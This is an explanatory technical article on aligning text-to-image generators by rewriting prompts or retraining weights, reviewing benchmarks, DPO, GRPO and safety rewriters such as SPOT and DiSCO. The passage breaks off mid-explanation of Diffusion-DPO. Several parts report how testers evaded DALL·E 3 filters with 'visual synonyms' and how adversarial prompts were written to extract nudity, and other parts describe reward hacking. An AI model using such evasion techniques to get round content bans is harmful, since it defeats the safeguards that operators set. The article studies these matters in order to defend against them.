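# Aligning image generators by rewriting prompts or by training the model

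## How image generators work and where they can be aligned

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers build one by training a neural network on very large numbers of captioned images to teach it which pictures go with which words. This training does not ensure that a picture matches what the user had in mind or follows the rules of the company running the service. Alignment aims to make pictures do both. Developers can change the prompt before it reaches the generator, usually by having a language model rewrite it, or they can train the generator further to change its weights, the learned numbers inside it.

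### From noise to picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or close relatives called flow-matching models. To train a diffusion model, developers mix a known amount of random noise into a real image and have a network predict the noise from the mixture. To make a new image, a sampling program starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current picture, and the program removes part of it and feeds the cleaner picture back into the network. In *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) write this step as $x_{t-1} = F(x_t, \epsilon_t, t)$, where $x_t$ is the picture at step $t$, $\epsilon_t$ is the network's prediction and $F$ is a fixed formula with no learned parameters. A single image takes dozens to hundreds of these steps, according to the survey *Advances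 in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026).

In flow matching, the network learns a velocity, the direction and speed at which each value in the picture should change. Training uses a straight line between some noise $z$ and a real image $x$, with points $(1-t)z + tx$ for $t$ between 0 and 1. The velocity along that line is $x - z$. If a pixel has the value −0.4 in the noise and 0.8 in the image, its velocity is 1.2, and a quarter of the way along the line its value is −0.1. During generation the final image is unknown, so the network predicts an average velocity over all the images that could result and updates this prediction as the picture takes shape. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) treats diffusion as one way of building the path from noise to data, and for most questions about alignment, diffusion and flow matching can be discussed together.

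The prompt enters through a text encoder, a language network that turns words into lists of numbers. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, describes the experiments behind DALL·E 3, the generator OpenAI released in 2023. An encoder called T5 XXL processed the prompt, and a mechanism called cross-attention fed the result into the network at each denoising step, so that the word "chair" could influence the region where a chair was forming. The encoder determines which distinctions in the prompt reach the rest of the network, whose weights determine what those distinctions look like.

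Faults can arise in the text encoder or in the generator. DALL·E 3 often dropped or added letters when it drew text, and Betker and colleagues suspected the encoder, which handles whole words rather than their spelling. The model was also unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of". They attributed this to the training captions, most of which were written by a program that was poor at stating where objects were, so the generator learned the same weakness. Rewording a prompt can avoid some of these faults, but only if the model can already draw what the new words describe.

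### The system in one formula

With a rewriter in front of the generator, the whole system is

$$x \sim G_\theta(x \mid r_\phi(p))$$

Here $p$ is the user's prompt, $r_\phi$ is the prompt rewriter, $G_\theta$ is the generator and $x$ is the image. The symbol $\sim$ means that $x$ is drawn at random. The generator starts from different noise each time, so one prompt can lead to many images. The rewriter is usually random too, since a language model can word the same request in different ways.

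The symbol $\phi$ stands for everything that determines the rewriter's behaviour, including the operator's standing instructions to the language model and that model's weights, which some developers train for rewriting. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights, including those of its text encoder. Prompt-level alignment changes only $\phi$, while weight-level alignment changes $\theta$. If a system has no rewriter, $r_\phi(p) = p$.

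### Two aims under one word

People use "alignment" for two aims. One is to give users what they want. For the prompt "two cats to the left of a red chair", a good image has exactly two cats, places them to the left of the chair, and makes the chair red. The user presumably also wants the image to look good.

The other aim is to follow an operator's rules, whoever the user is. For example, a company may ban sexualised images of real people, and the user may be trying to get one. If one sample in ten puts the cats on the wrong side, the user can simply generate another image. The same failure rate would make the ban nearly useless, because a determined user can keep trying until a request gets through. A prompt rewriter should also treat the two cases differently, preserving the meaning of the prompt about cats but changing or refusing a prompt for a banned image.

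Such a ban is hard to enforce by checking words alone. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), testers of early versions got round restrictions with "visual synonyms", such as "red liquid" for blood. An early version also sometimes drew recognisable public figures when the prompt didn't name them. One of OpenAI's examples is a prompt in which "a political leader" had already replaced Kim Jong-un's name.

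*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) automatically tests how well image generators follow requests like the one about cats. Its 553 short prompts, made from templates, fall into six groups: one object, two objects, a count from two to four, a colour, a relative position, and two objects in two different colours. An object detector finds the objects in each image. Simple rules then check the count, or compare the centres of the detected boxes to check position, and a second model identifies the colours. An image passes only if everything in the prompt is right, and the overall score is the average of the six groups' scores. The pass-or-fail verdicts agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time. The prompt about cats is harder than anything in GenEval because it combines a count, a position and a colour, which GenEval tests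 separately.

In 2023 the strongest model that Ghosh and colleagues tested on GenEval passed 61% overall, and none passed more than 15% on position. *RAISE* (2026), a method that refines images without training the generator, now reaches 0.94 out of 1. But *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a "benchmark drift" in which a fixed judge fails to keep up with newer generators. *EPIC* (2026), another method that works while the image is being made, reports a recheck by GPT-5.5 of 227 of its images that GenEval had marked wrong. GPT-5.5 rated 190 of them correct. That audit relied on another model and covered only the failures, so it cannot show how many passes were undeserved. Still, a difference of a few points near the top of the GenEval scale now carries little information.

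### Training on scores and comparisons

To train toward either aim, developers need a score for how good an image is, which a reward model supplies. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a widely used reward model, PickScore, in *Pick-a-Pic*. They ran a web app in which people typed their own prompts, saw two images and picked the better one or declared a tie. They then used about 584,000 of these judgements to retrain CLIP, a pair of networks that turn texts and images into comparable lists of numbers. PickScore measures how closely the prompt's numbers match the image's.

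The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If two images have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person prefers image 1 is

$$\sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

When two images have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%. It rises to 73% if the first image's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible.

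On held-out choices, PickScore was right 70.5% of the time, against 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for guessing. The experts, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, had to predict strangers' preferences without knowing what those strangers had in mind, so the comparison slightly favors the model. More important for the cats, Kirstain and colleagues found that PickScore sometimes scored the prettier image above the one that was faithful to the prompt. It also does not measure compliance with a ban, so an operator would need a different scorer for that, such as a classifier for sexual content.

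A model that trains hard on an imperfect score can learn to raise the score while the images get worse, a failure known as reward hacking. Developers therefore commonly add a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(q, y)\,] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

In this objective, $q$ is the input, $y$ is the output, $\pi$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much $\pi$ differs from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference. The same objective can train either a prompt rewriter, where $y$ is a new prompt, or an image generator, where $y$ is an image.

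Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that one can pursue this objective without training a separate reward model. The method, DPO, rests on a short piece of algebra. The best possible $\pi$ for a given reward has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid q) = \frac{1}{Z(q)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid q)\, e^{r(q,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(q)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is very expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(q)$. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same input, so the awkward term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs only pairs, each with a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$:

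$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid q)} \right)$$

At the start, $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so both logarithms are zero and the model in effect gives the two images in each pair equal odds of winning. Each update then makes winners more probable and losers less probable, giving the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, a language model could degenerate.

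Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, works from fresh samples instead of stored pairs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on teaching language models mathematics, introduced it as a cheaper form of reinforcement learning. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It draws a group of outputs for the same input, scores them all, and uses the group's own average as the expectation. The advantage of output $i$, which determines how far training should encourage or discourage it, is

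$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a generator draws four images of the cats and the chair, and a scorer gives one point each for the right count, position and colour. The images earn 3, 1, 0 and 0 points.

| Image | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1.63 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −1 | −0.82 |
| D | 0 | −1 | −0.82 |

The mean is 1. The squared differences add up to 6, so the variance is 1.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.22. Training makes outputs like A more likely and outputs like C and D less likely, while B has no effect because its reward is exactly average. Only relative rewards matter, so the model would have learned nothing if all four images had earned 3 points.

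Two mechanisms keep the updates small. The algorithm compares each output's probability under the current model with its probability under the slightly older model that produced it. Once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1 in the direction the advantage pushes it, the output stops contributing to the update. GRPO also keeps the KL penalty. In *DeepSeekMath* the groups had 64 outputs, which is practical when an output is a page of text. Generating an image takes a full run of denoising steps, and the probability of a finished image is hard to compute with a diffusion model, so both DPO and GRPO need adapting before they can train an image generator. Liu and colleagues count more than 200 papers on adapting GRPO since mid-2025.

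### Control without changing the rewriter or the weights

An output filter is a separate classifier that checks the finished image and can block it. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI first labelled the filter's training images by whether their prompts looked unsafe, but unsafe prompts often gave harmless pictures. The filter also missed images in which only a small area was offensive. On 64 hard cases, most of them of that sort, the first version caught 1.6%. OpenAI then cleaned up the labels, added training images with offensive patches pasted in, and had the filter check three crops of each picture, which raised the figure to 78.1%. Newer systems use a more general model. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI describes a safety model that reasons about the request and the content policy, and can block both the inputs and the final image. A filter can only withhold a bad image, so it suits the ban much better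 than the cats.

Sampling-time guidance steers the denoising steps while they run. In the most common form, classifier-free guidance, the network makes two predictions at each step, $\epsilon_c$ for the prompt and $\epsilon_n$ for an empty prompt or a negative one, which lists things to avoid. The sampler then uses

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_n + w(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_n)$$

At $w = 1$ the negative prompt has no effect, and higher values push the image further from it. A classifier can also steer sampling. When DALL·E 3's filter flagged an image as sexual, the system ran the prompt again and used the filter's classifier to push sampling away from such content. The launch version still produced suggestive images 0.7% of the time on innocent-sounding prompts chosen because they tended to produce such images.

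Steering can also target a reward model. Zhang and colleagues adjust the generator's predictions at each step to raise HPSv2, a preference score similar to PickScore. On Stable Diffusion 3, an open generator, this added 14.1 points, while drawing ten images and keeping the best added 2.4. On ImageReward, a score they had not optimised, the two methods made almost the same gains, 0.18 for steering and 0.16 for keeping the best of ten. Much of the extra improvement from steering therefore seems specific to HPSv2.

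### How DALL·E 3 made the separate rewriter common

DALL·E 3 needed a rewriter because of how OpenAI had trained it. Captions from the web tend to be short and are often wrong, so Betker and colleagues trained a program to write long, detailed ones, which made up 95% of the captions in DALL·E 3's training. This made the generator follow prompts better, but it now worked best with long descriptions, and people type short ones, so OpenAI used GPT-4 to expand each request. On DrawBench, a set of deliberately tricky prompts, expansion raised DALL·E 3's share of correct images from 70.4% to 81.0%. Stable Diffusion XL, an older open generator, gained less, rising from 46.9% to 51.1%. A vision model judged the images, and Betker and colleagues found it no better than chance at tasks such as counting objects, so these figures are a poor measure of whether an image shows the right number of objects.

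OpenAI then also used the rewriter in ChatGPT to remove the names of public figures, describe branded objects in generic terms, and specify more varied people where a prompt left their appearance open. The rewriter sometimes overdid the variety, as when it added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to the potato citizens in a prompt about tiny potato kings. OpenAI also tried a second rewriting pass, which raised its internal score for variety in people's appearance from 64.0 to as much as 77.1, but launched without it, citing latency as one of the reasons.

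Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, also rewrote every DALL·E 3 prompt automatically and returned the new text to outside developers in a field called revised_prompt. OpenAI changed the design in March 2025, when it built image generation directly into its language model GPT-4o, as its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) explains. A year later, OpenAI added a thinking mode that, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), uses reasoning to turn a basic prompt into a finished image. This mode covers much of what the separate rewriter did.

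## Aligning by rewriting the prompt

OpenAI's rewriter for DALL·E 3 rewrote prompts before any image was generated. Many later systems generate an image from the rewritten prompt, score it, and use the score to find better wording. Rewriting leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so it also works on commercial generators whose weights are private.

### From prompt to score

A language model writes several rewrites of the user's prompt. The frozen generator draws an image from each rewrite, and a scorer rates the images. The scorer is usually a reward model or a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images. The system can return the best image, or it can use the scores to train the language model to write a better first rewrite.

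Kim, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards*, state the goal as a search. With $p$ for the user's prompt and $p'$ for a rewrite, the best rewrite is

$$p^\star = \arg\max_{p' \in \mathcal{M}(p)} \; \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,[\,R(G_\theta(p', \epsilon),\, p)\,]$$

Here $\mathcal{M}(p)$ is the set of prompts that mean the same as $p$, $\epsilon$ is the starting noise and $R$ is the score. Averaging over noise favours wording that usually works over wording that worked once by luck. The score compares the image with the user's prompt $p$. If it used the rewrite instead, a rewriter could turn "two cats to the left of a red chair" into "a cat near a chair" and get a full score for an easier picture. Nobody can list every prompt in $\mathcal{M}(p)$, so in practice the rewriter is instructed to preserve the meaning, and the only other check is the score, which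 may miss some changes.

The simplest rewriters skip the scoring. A developer instructs a language model, perhaps with a few examples, to make prompts clearer and more detailed, then sends the rewritten prompts to the generator. In *POET*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried this on FLUX.1-dev, an open generator. It scored 0.70 on GenEval with the original prompts, 0.73 when the language model had only written instructions, and 0.74 when it also had examples.

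A developer can also run the whole search each time a request comes in. Kim and colleagues' method, RATTPO, tries 160 rewrites per prompt in 20 rounds of eight. In each round after the first, the language model uses the scores of earlier rewrites to write four guesses about what raises the score, such as more specific lighting. It then writes two new rewrites for each guess. These guesses replace a hand-written description of the score. Without that description, an ordinary search needed about twice as many rewrites to do equally well. RATTPO suits a service whose users have different tastes, because it needs no training for each new scorer. But it has to generate images for all 160 rewrites before choosing one.

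### POET, a trained rewriter

Most of that work happens during training, before the first user arrives. POET's strongest rewriter is a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open language model. For the prompt about the cats, it would write five candidate rewrites, using a setting that makes its wording unusually varied. The frozen generator would then draw one image for each.

A vision-language model then compares the images two at a time on three criteria. Image quality covers faults such as malformed bodies and impossible shadows. For general alignment, the model breaks the prompt into questions, such as whether there are two cats, and picks the image that does better on them. Physical alignment covers only counts, positions, and whether each colour or size belongs to the right object.

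The judge compares each pair in both orders, which should cancel any tendency to favour the image shown first. Five images make 20 ordered pairs, so the three criteria produce 60 verdicts per prompt. An image gains a point for each win and loses one for each defeat, and a tie changes nothing. Each image appears in eight ordered pairs, judged on three criteria, so its total can range from −24 to 24. The rewrite whose image has the highest total becomes the winner $y_w$ in the DPO loss, the one whose image has the lowest becomes the loser $y_l$, and the other three are discarded.

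Chen and colleagues do this for 10,000 prompts, train the rewriter on the resulting pairs, and repeat the process with the improved rewriter. That rewriter also becomes the new reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so each new round penalizes changes from the previous round's rewriter. Six rounds use each of about 60,000 training prompts once, which works out to 300,000 images and 3.6 million verdicts. Training ran on 64 H100 GPUs. They updated only a LoRA, a small add-on set of weights, and found that training the full rewriter brought no consistent gain.

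They chose DPO over GRPO because they thought it was easier to pick the better of two images than to score each one reliably. They also skipped the usual first stage, in which a model imitates good examples. In early tests, that stage made the rewriter less exploratory and tied it too closely to its training prompts.

On FLUX.1-dev, POET raised the GenEval score from 0.70 to 0.79:

| Prompts given to FLUX.1-dev | Counting | Position | Two coloured objects | Overall |
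|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Rewritten from instructions | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Instructions with examples | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| RePrompt | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| POET | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

Nearly two thirds of POET's gain came from position, while counting barely changed. FLUX.1-dev could evidently draw many of these layouts already, but seldom did so from GenEval's terse prompts. Simple rewriting with instructions alone also achieved much of the improvement in position, but it made counting and matching colours to objects worse. The main benefit of training was a more even result, without those losses.

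RePrompt, a 2025 system by Wu and colleagues, uses GRPO to train a rewriter to reason before writing a new prompt. It beats POET on position. POET has the higher overall score, but this is weak evidence for DPO over GRPO because RePrompt's rewriter has only 3 billion parameters. Within POET, the rewriter's size does not seem to matter much. On FLUX.1-schnell, a faster relative of FLUX.1-dev, POET raised the score from 0.67 to 0.73 with a 3-billion-parameter rewriter and to 0.75 with the 70-billion-parameter one.

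Human annotators also preferred images from POET's rewrites to images from the original prompts, though by less than the GenEval score might suggest. On real requests from Pick-a-Pic, the rewrites won 62% of the time on faithfulness to the prompt, 56% on looks and 55% on image quality, where 50% would mean no difference.

The choice of score strongly affects the results, as adding looks as a fourth criterion shows. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare FLUX.1-schnell's images with DALL·E 3's. With the fourth criterion, FLUX's share of wins on looks rose from 48% to 82%, but its share on faithfulness fell from 56% to 42%, about the same as with no rewriting. The rewriter had learned to add objects and decoration, which crowded out what the user had asked for.

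#### Moving the rewriter to another generator

A rewriter would be much easier to maintain if it still worked when the operator changed generators. Chen and colleagues trained rewriters with four generators and tested each rewriter on two of those generators. On FLUX.1-schnell, rewriters trained with another generator scored between 0.74 and 0.79, against 0.75 for the one trained with FLUX.1-schnell. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they scored between 0.75 and 0.78, against 0.76 for its own rewriter and 0.70 for the original prompts. So POET seems to learn what generators in general respond to. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because generators train on similar captions.

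Janus-Pro, a model that both interprets and produces images, is an exception. POET's rewrites lowered its GenEval score from 0.79 to 0.68 and its counting score from 0.59 to 0.38. Rewriting from instructions and examples was just as harmful. Yet POET improved Janus-Pro's results on two other benchmarks, T2I-CompBench++ and TIFA. Chen and colleagues suspect that Janus-Pro is overfitted to GenEval, in which case any departure from the benchmark's short phrases would lower its score. Whatever the cause, an operator who switches generators needs to test the rewriter again.

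### Splitting the work among modules

POET's rewriter determines in a single pass what to add, how to phrase it and what to leave alone. *APE* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides this work among several modules. A router picks the aspects of the prompt that need more detail, a separate rewriter expands each one, and a composer assembles the final prompt. All the modules are small language models trained by reinforcement learning on scores of the resulting images. APE also handles requests to edit an existing picture, where the router can leave a simple instruction unchanged.

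Huang and colleagues' examples show that rewriting a prompt in one pass can lose details. When asked for a father and son asleep in the same position and the same plaid pyjamas, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote a prompt with neither the pyjamas nor the matching pose. It also dropped the sentence from a request for a cactus astronaut with a sentence written on its helmet. APE's modules kept all of these details but also made changes that weren't requested. When asked for a Shiba Inu with a square watermelon body, they also gave it a watermelon slice for a head.

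These hand-picked examples compare the trained modules with a one-pass rewriter, so they cannot separate the benefit of training from that of dividing the work. Huang and colleagues also trained a one-pass version, which improved substantially, and report that the modules help most on prompts with many interacting requirements. Overall, training moved small rewriters from 9% behind large commercial ones to between 3% behind and 2% ahead. Other developers train the rewriter together with the generator, or let one model do both jobs by reasoning before it draws.

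### Rewriting to enforce rules

A rewriter that enforces a ban has to change the few prompts that would lead to forbidden images and leave the rest alone. It can't tell them apart from the text alone, as the visual synonyms used against DALL·E 3 showed. The three methods below therefore all check the image at some point, but they differ in what they do next.

#### SPOT: the nearest safer prompt

In *SPOT*, Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026) define a prompt's risk as the average unsafety score of the images the frozen generator produces from it. The operator sets a tolerance $\tau$. A prompt whose risk is below $\tau$ should stay unchanged, and a riskier one should be replaced with the closest prompt that is safe enough.

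Measuring the true risk of every candidate would mean drawing many images, so SPOT first uses a cheaper estimate. A language model proposes rewrites and gives each an unsafety score $\hat{u}$ from the text alone. SPOT then picks the rewrite with the lowest value of

$$J(p') = d(p, p') + \alpha \max(0,\, \hat{u}(p') - \tau)$$

The distance $d$ measures how much the rewrite's meaning differs from the original's, using the angle between numerical representations of the two texts. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty for exceeding the tolerance.

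Suppose that $\tau$ is 0.05, $\alpha$ is 2, and the user asks for a gory picture of a knight. A rewrite that only softens one adjective might have a distance of 0.2 and a risk of 0.30, for a total of 0.7. "A weary knight after a battle" might have a distance of 0.5 and a risk of 0.04, for a total of 0.5. A prompt for an empty castle would have no risk, but its distance of 1.2 would make it a worse choice than the weary knight.

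SPOT then draws the image, and a vision-language model checks it against the same $\tau$. If the image fails, the search starts again with new candidates. This took 1.78 attempts on average. When the attempts run out, as they did for 3.6% of prompts, SPOT returns the last image even though it failed the check. An operator with a strict ban would presumably block the image instead.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SPOT cut the share of inappropriate images from 51% to 4% on one set of unsafe prompts, from 36% to 6% on another, and from 52% to 4% on a third. Four kinds of adversarial prompt, written to evade defences, raised the share on the first set to at most 6%.

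SPOT affected ordinary users very little. It left 97.7% of 3,000 harmless captions unchanged, compared with 25.9% for POSI, an earlier safety rewriter that works from text alone. CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its text, fell from 33.42 to 33.36. But because SPOT rarely changes harmless captions, these figures are weak evidence of how well it preserves the user's request when it does rewrite a prompt.

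Some loss there is unavoidable. Lee and colleagues prove that an intervention can lower a prompt's risk only by as much as it changes the distribution of images:

$$u(G \mid p) \ge u(G^* \mid p) - \mathrm{TV}(G, G^*)$$

$G^*$ is the original generator, $G$ is the system after the intervention, and $u$ is the risk. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $G^*$ and $G$ assign to any one set of images. If a prompt yields an unsafe image half the time and the operator tolerates 5%, the distance must be at least 0.45. The same bound applies to weight-level alignment. A selective rewriter is attractive mainly because it lets the operator avoid that change on prompts that were already safe.

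#### Iterative refinement: look, then rewrite

In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025) use the image earlier in the process. The generator first makes an image from the user's original prompt. A vision-language model then takes both as input and either keeps the image or writes a new prompt for another try.

To train this model, they had GPT-4.1 make the same choice for 3,390 risky prompts and their images, and used its answers as examples. They then applied GRPO, rewarding each revision by how much it improved safety and faithfulness. They also gave a small bonus for keeping the image, to discourage needless revisions.

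On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of inappropriate images fell from 49% to 18% after one round and to 13% after three. With POSI, the share was 24%. Faithfulness also fell, from a text-match score of 0.233 after one round to 0.212 after three. A model with 7 billion parameters instead of 3 billion kept more of the meaning (0.239 after three rounds) but left 16% of images inappropriate. One of the two classifiers used to measure safety also supplied the training reward, which may make the safety results look better than they are.

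The bonus for keeping pictures did not stop needless edits. By the third round, the smaller model had accepted a picture in only 15% of cases, compared with 89% for the larger one. When Lee and colleagues ran iterative refinement on harmless captions, it rewrote almost half of them, and CLIPScore fell from 33.42 to 30.10. Lee and colleagues developed a rival method, but their result is consistent with Jeon and colleagues' own figures.

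#### DiSCO: adding words that steer toward safe images

*DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) leaves the user's prompt unchanged and adds a short string of text after it. The method first requires 25 safe and 25 unsafe images, labeled by people, from the generator it is meant to protect. It then intervenes only when a detector finds nudity in a finished image.

A language model then builds the added text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it suggests several continuations, and the generator makes a rough image for each. Each continuation's score is its image's average similarity to a sample of the safe pictures minus the image's average similarity to a sample of the unsafe ones. The search keeps the four highest-scoring continuations for the next step. Twelve steps require 180 rough images, and the search takes 72 to 140 seconds for each flagged prompt.

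Zhang and colleagues tested DiSCO on four generators, and on four defended versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts designed to extract nudity. The share of prompts that succeeded fell from 32.9% to 18.8% on average, and from 67.1% to 46.2% on the undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4. When they forced DiSCO to act on harmless captions too, the match between text and image dropped by about 5%. Occasionally the added words introduce something very common in the training data, such as the cartoon Minions, that dominates the picture.

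The test's design exaggerates these reductions. DiSCO acts only on prompts whose first image was unsafe, and all other prompts count as safe before and after, so the measured rate of unsafe images cannot rise. Generating another image from a flagged prompt will also sometimes give a safe one. In a separate test on 340 prompts whose first image had been unsafe, adding random text left 73.2% of the images unsafe, and DiSCO's search left 63.1%. Well over half of the improvement on these prompts therefore required no search.

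DiSCO's search had a larger relative effect when combined with another defence. RECE, which edits the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4, let 12.7% of the attacks through on its own and 4.0% with DiSCO added.

All three methods were tested mostly on open generators released between 2022 and 2024. The tests used different unsafe prompts, so their percentages cannot be used to rank the methods. SPOT still has the most useful combination of properties for an operator, because it rarely changes harmless prompts and checks the image before returning it.

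### The limit of reach

However good a rewriter becomes, all it can do is choose the text that the frozen generator receives. Let $A$ be the set of images that satisfy the user, and let $\rho(p' \mid p)$ be the probability that the rewriter turns $p$ into $p'$. The chance of a satisfactory image is then

$$\Pr(A \mid p) = \sum_{p'} \rho(p' \mid p)\, G_\theta(A \mid p') \;\le\; \max_{p'} G_\theta(A \mid p')$$

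The middle expression is an average of the success rates of different wordings, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. No rewriter can therefore achieve a higher success rate than the best wording, however its developers train it.

Suppose a generator gets the prompt about the cats right in 30% of images. Its training captions may have described layouts differently, and it may succeed 70% of the time with "two cats on the left side of the picture, a red chair on the right side". A rewriter that finds this wording more than doubles the success rate, but if no other wording works better, rewriting alone can't raise it above 70%. Drawing two images from the new prompt and keeping a correct one would succeed 91% of the time, assuming a reliable judge. The extra gain comes from selecting among images, so results for systems that redraw and check overstate what the new wording achieves.

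Now suppose that the generator never learned to keep colours apart, so it nearly always draws red cats along with the red chair, however the prompt is worded. Almost any picture has some tiny probability of appearing, but rewriting is of no practical use if the best wording succeeds only once in a thousand images. The developer then has to change the weights or switch generators.

Rewriting prompts to enforce bans has a different limit. The rewriter can nearly always get a safe picture, if only by asking for a bowl of fruit, but it is harder to stay close to what the user meant. If a request for a portrait of an actor includes one suggestive detail, the rewriter can remove the detail and keep the portrait. But if the whole point of the request is a sexualised image of the actor, no safe rewrite can give the user what they asked for, and a refusal would be more honest.

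Rewriting also leaves the generator able to draw forbidden images. A prompt can still produce one if it passes through the rewriter with its meaning intact or bypasses the rewriter.

### Which errors rewriting repairs

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *One Rewrite to Fix Them All?*, examined ordinary mistakes by type. Their system, TARA, generates an image from the user's prompt and breaks the prompt into small questions, such as whether the image shows cats and whether there are two. A vision-language model answers the questions from the image. TARA then sorts each failure into one of eight types: missing object, wrong count, wrong attribute, wrong relation, wrong action, missing or illegible text, wrong style, and a mismatch in the overall scene.

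Each type of error has its own repair. For a wrong count, the new prompt gives the number as a word and a digit and asks for the objects to be spaced apart, as in "exactly three cats (3), three separate cats, evenly spaced". For a wrong relation, it specifies where each object goes in the picture. A language model combines the repairs into one prompt, and the generator draws a second image. TARA keeps that image only if it satisfies more of the questions than the first did.

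The share of questions satisfied on a benchmark called DSG rose from 68% to 76%, averaged over four generators. VisualPrompter, which also uses the first image but expands the prompt the same way whatever the fault, reached 71%. Four older rewriters that never use the image averaged between 42% and 65%, worse than the original prompts. Three of them scored well above the original prompts for visual appeal, the same trade-off that POET's fourth criterion produced.

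TARA improved on the original prompts for all eight types. Some of DSG's prompts come from collections that focus on one kind of difficulty, and the results for these collections show where the gains were larger. The figures below are also averages over the four generators, and they count every question about the image, not only those about the named difficulty.

| Prompts that concentrate on | Original prompt | After repair |
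|---|---|---|
| Relations between objects | 75% | 87% |
| Counts | 58% | 70% |
| Written text | 65% | 73% |
| Body poses | 64% | 70% |

Scores improved most for prompts about relations and counts, although those about counts started so low that many of their questions still failed afterwards. Scores improved less for prompts about text and poses.

TARA did not reliably fix any type of error. Depending on the type, it kept the repaired image in only 22.5% to 29.7% of cases. In the rest, the repaired image was no better overall, either because the fault remained or because something else had gone wrong. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points when Liu and colleagues made the system accept every repair, and by 3.8 points when they removed the repairs written for specific error types. The wording of the repairs therefore matters, but much of the benefit depends on rejecting bad ones.

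The model that decides which image to keep also produces the main accuracy scores, which favours TARA. When four other models rescored the images, TARA still scored higher than VisualPrompter, but its lead fell from about 4 points to between 2.4 and 3.2. In 100 sampled cases from two generators, people found the repaired image more faithful 62% of the time for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and preferred the original 18% of the time. For FLUX.1-dev, the figures were 58% and 20%.

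Rewriting a prompt can also raise its score by guessing at details the user never specified. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for a "few" white flowers with a "few" leaves behind them. TARA changed this to exactly two flowers and five leaves. The resulting image passed every question, but it isn't what a user who wanted a loose handful of flowers had in mind.

Switching to a stronger generator could help more than the repairs did. Images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 satisfied 62% of the DSG questions with the original prompts and 70% after TARA's repairs. Images from FLUX.1-dev satisfied 75% without rewriting and 82% with it.

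## Aligning by training the generator

If no prompt stops a generator from making the cats red when only the chair should be, a developer who has the weights can train it not to. Training can teach a generator to produce images that people prefer or to avoid drawing certain things. Developers can use DPO and GRPO for both purposes after adapting them to diffusion models.

### Learning from stored pairs

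A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. A diffusion model can reach the same picture through countless sequences of noisy images, and computing the picture's exact probability would mean adding up the probabilities of all of them. Diffusion-DPO, the version of DPO for diffusion models, instead uses the network's error in predicting noise.

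The reason this works is visible in a single denoising step. A sampler with some randomness computes an average next picture, $\mu_\theta$, and adds a little noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$. For a prompt $c$, the log-probability of the step is

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\,\|x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2 + \text{const}$$

The step is more probable when $\mu_\theta$ is closer to the picture that came next. When the developer knows the image and the noise mixed into it, the distance from $\mu_\theta$ to the correct average is proportional to the error in the predicted noise. So a network that predicts the noise in noisy copies of an image with small errors gives that image a high probability.

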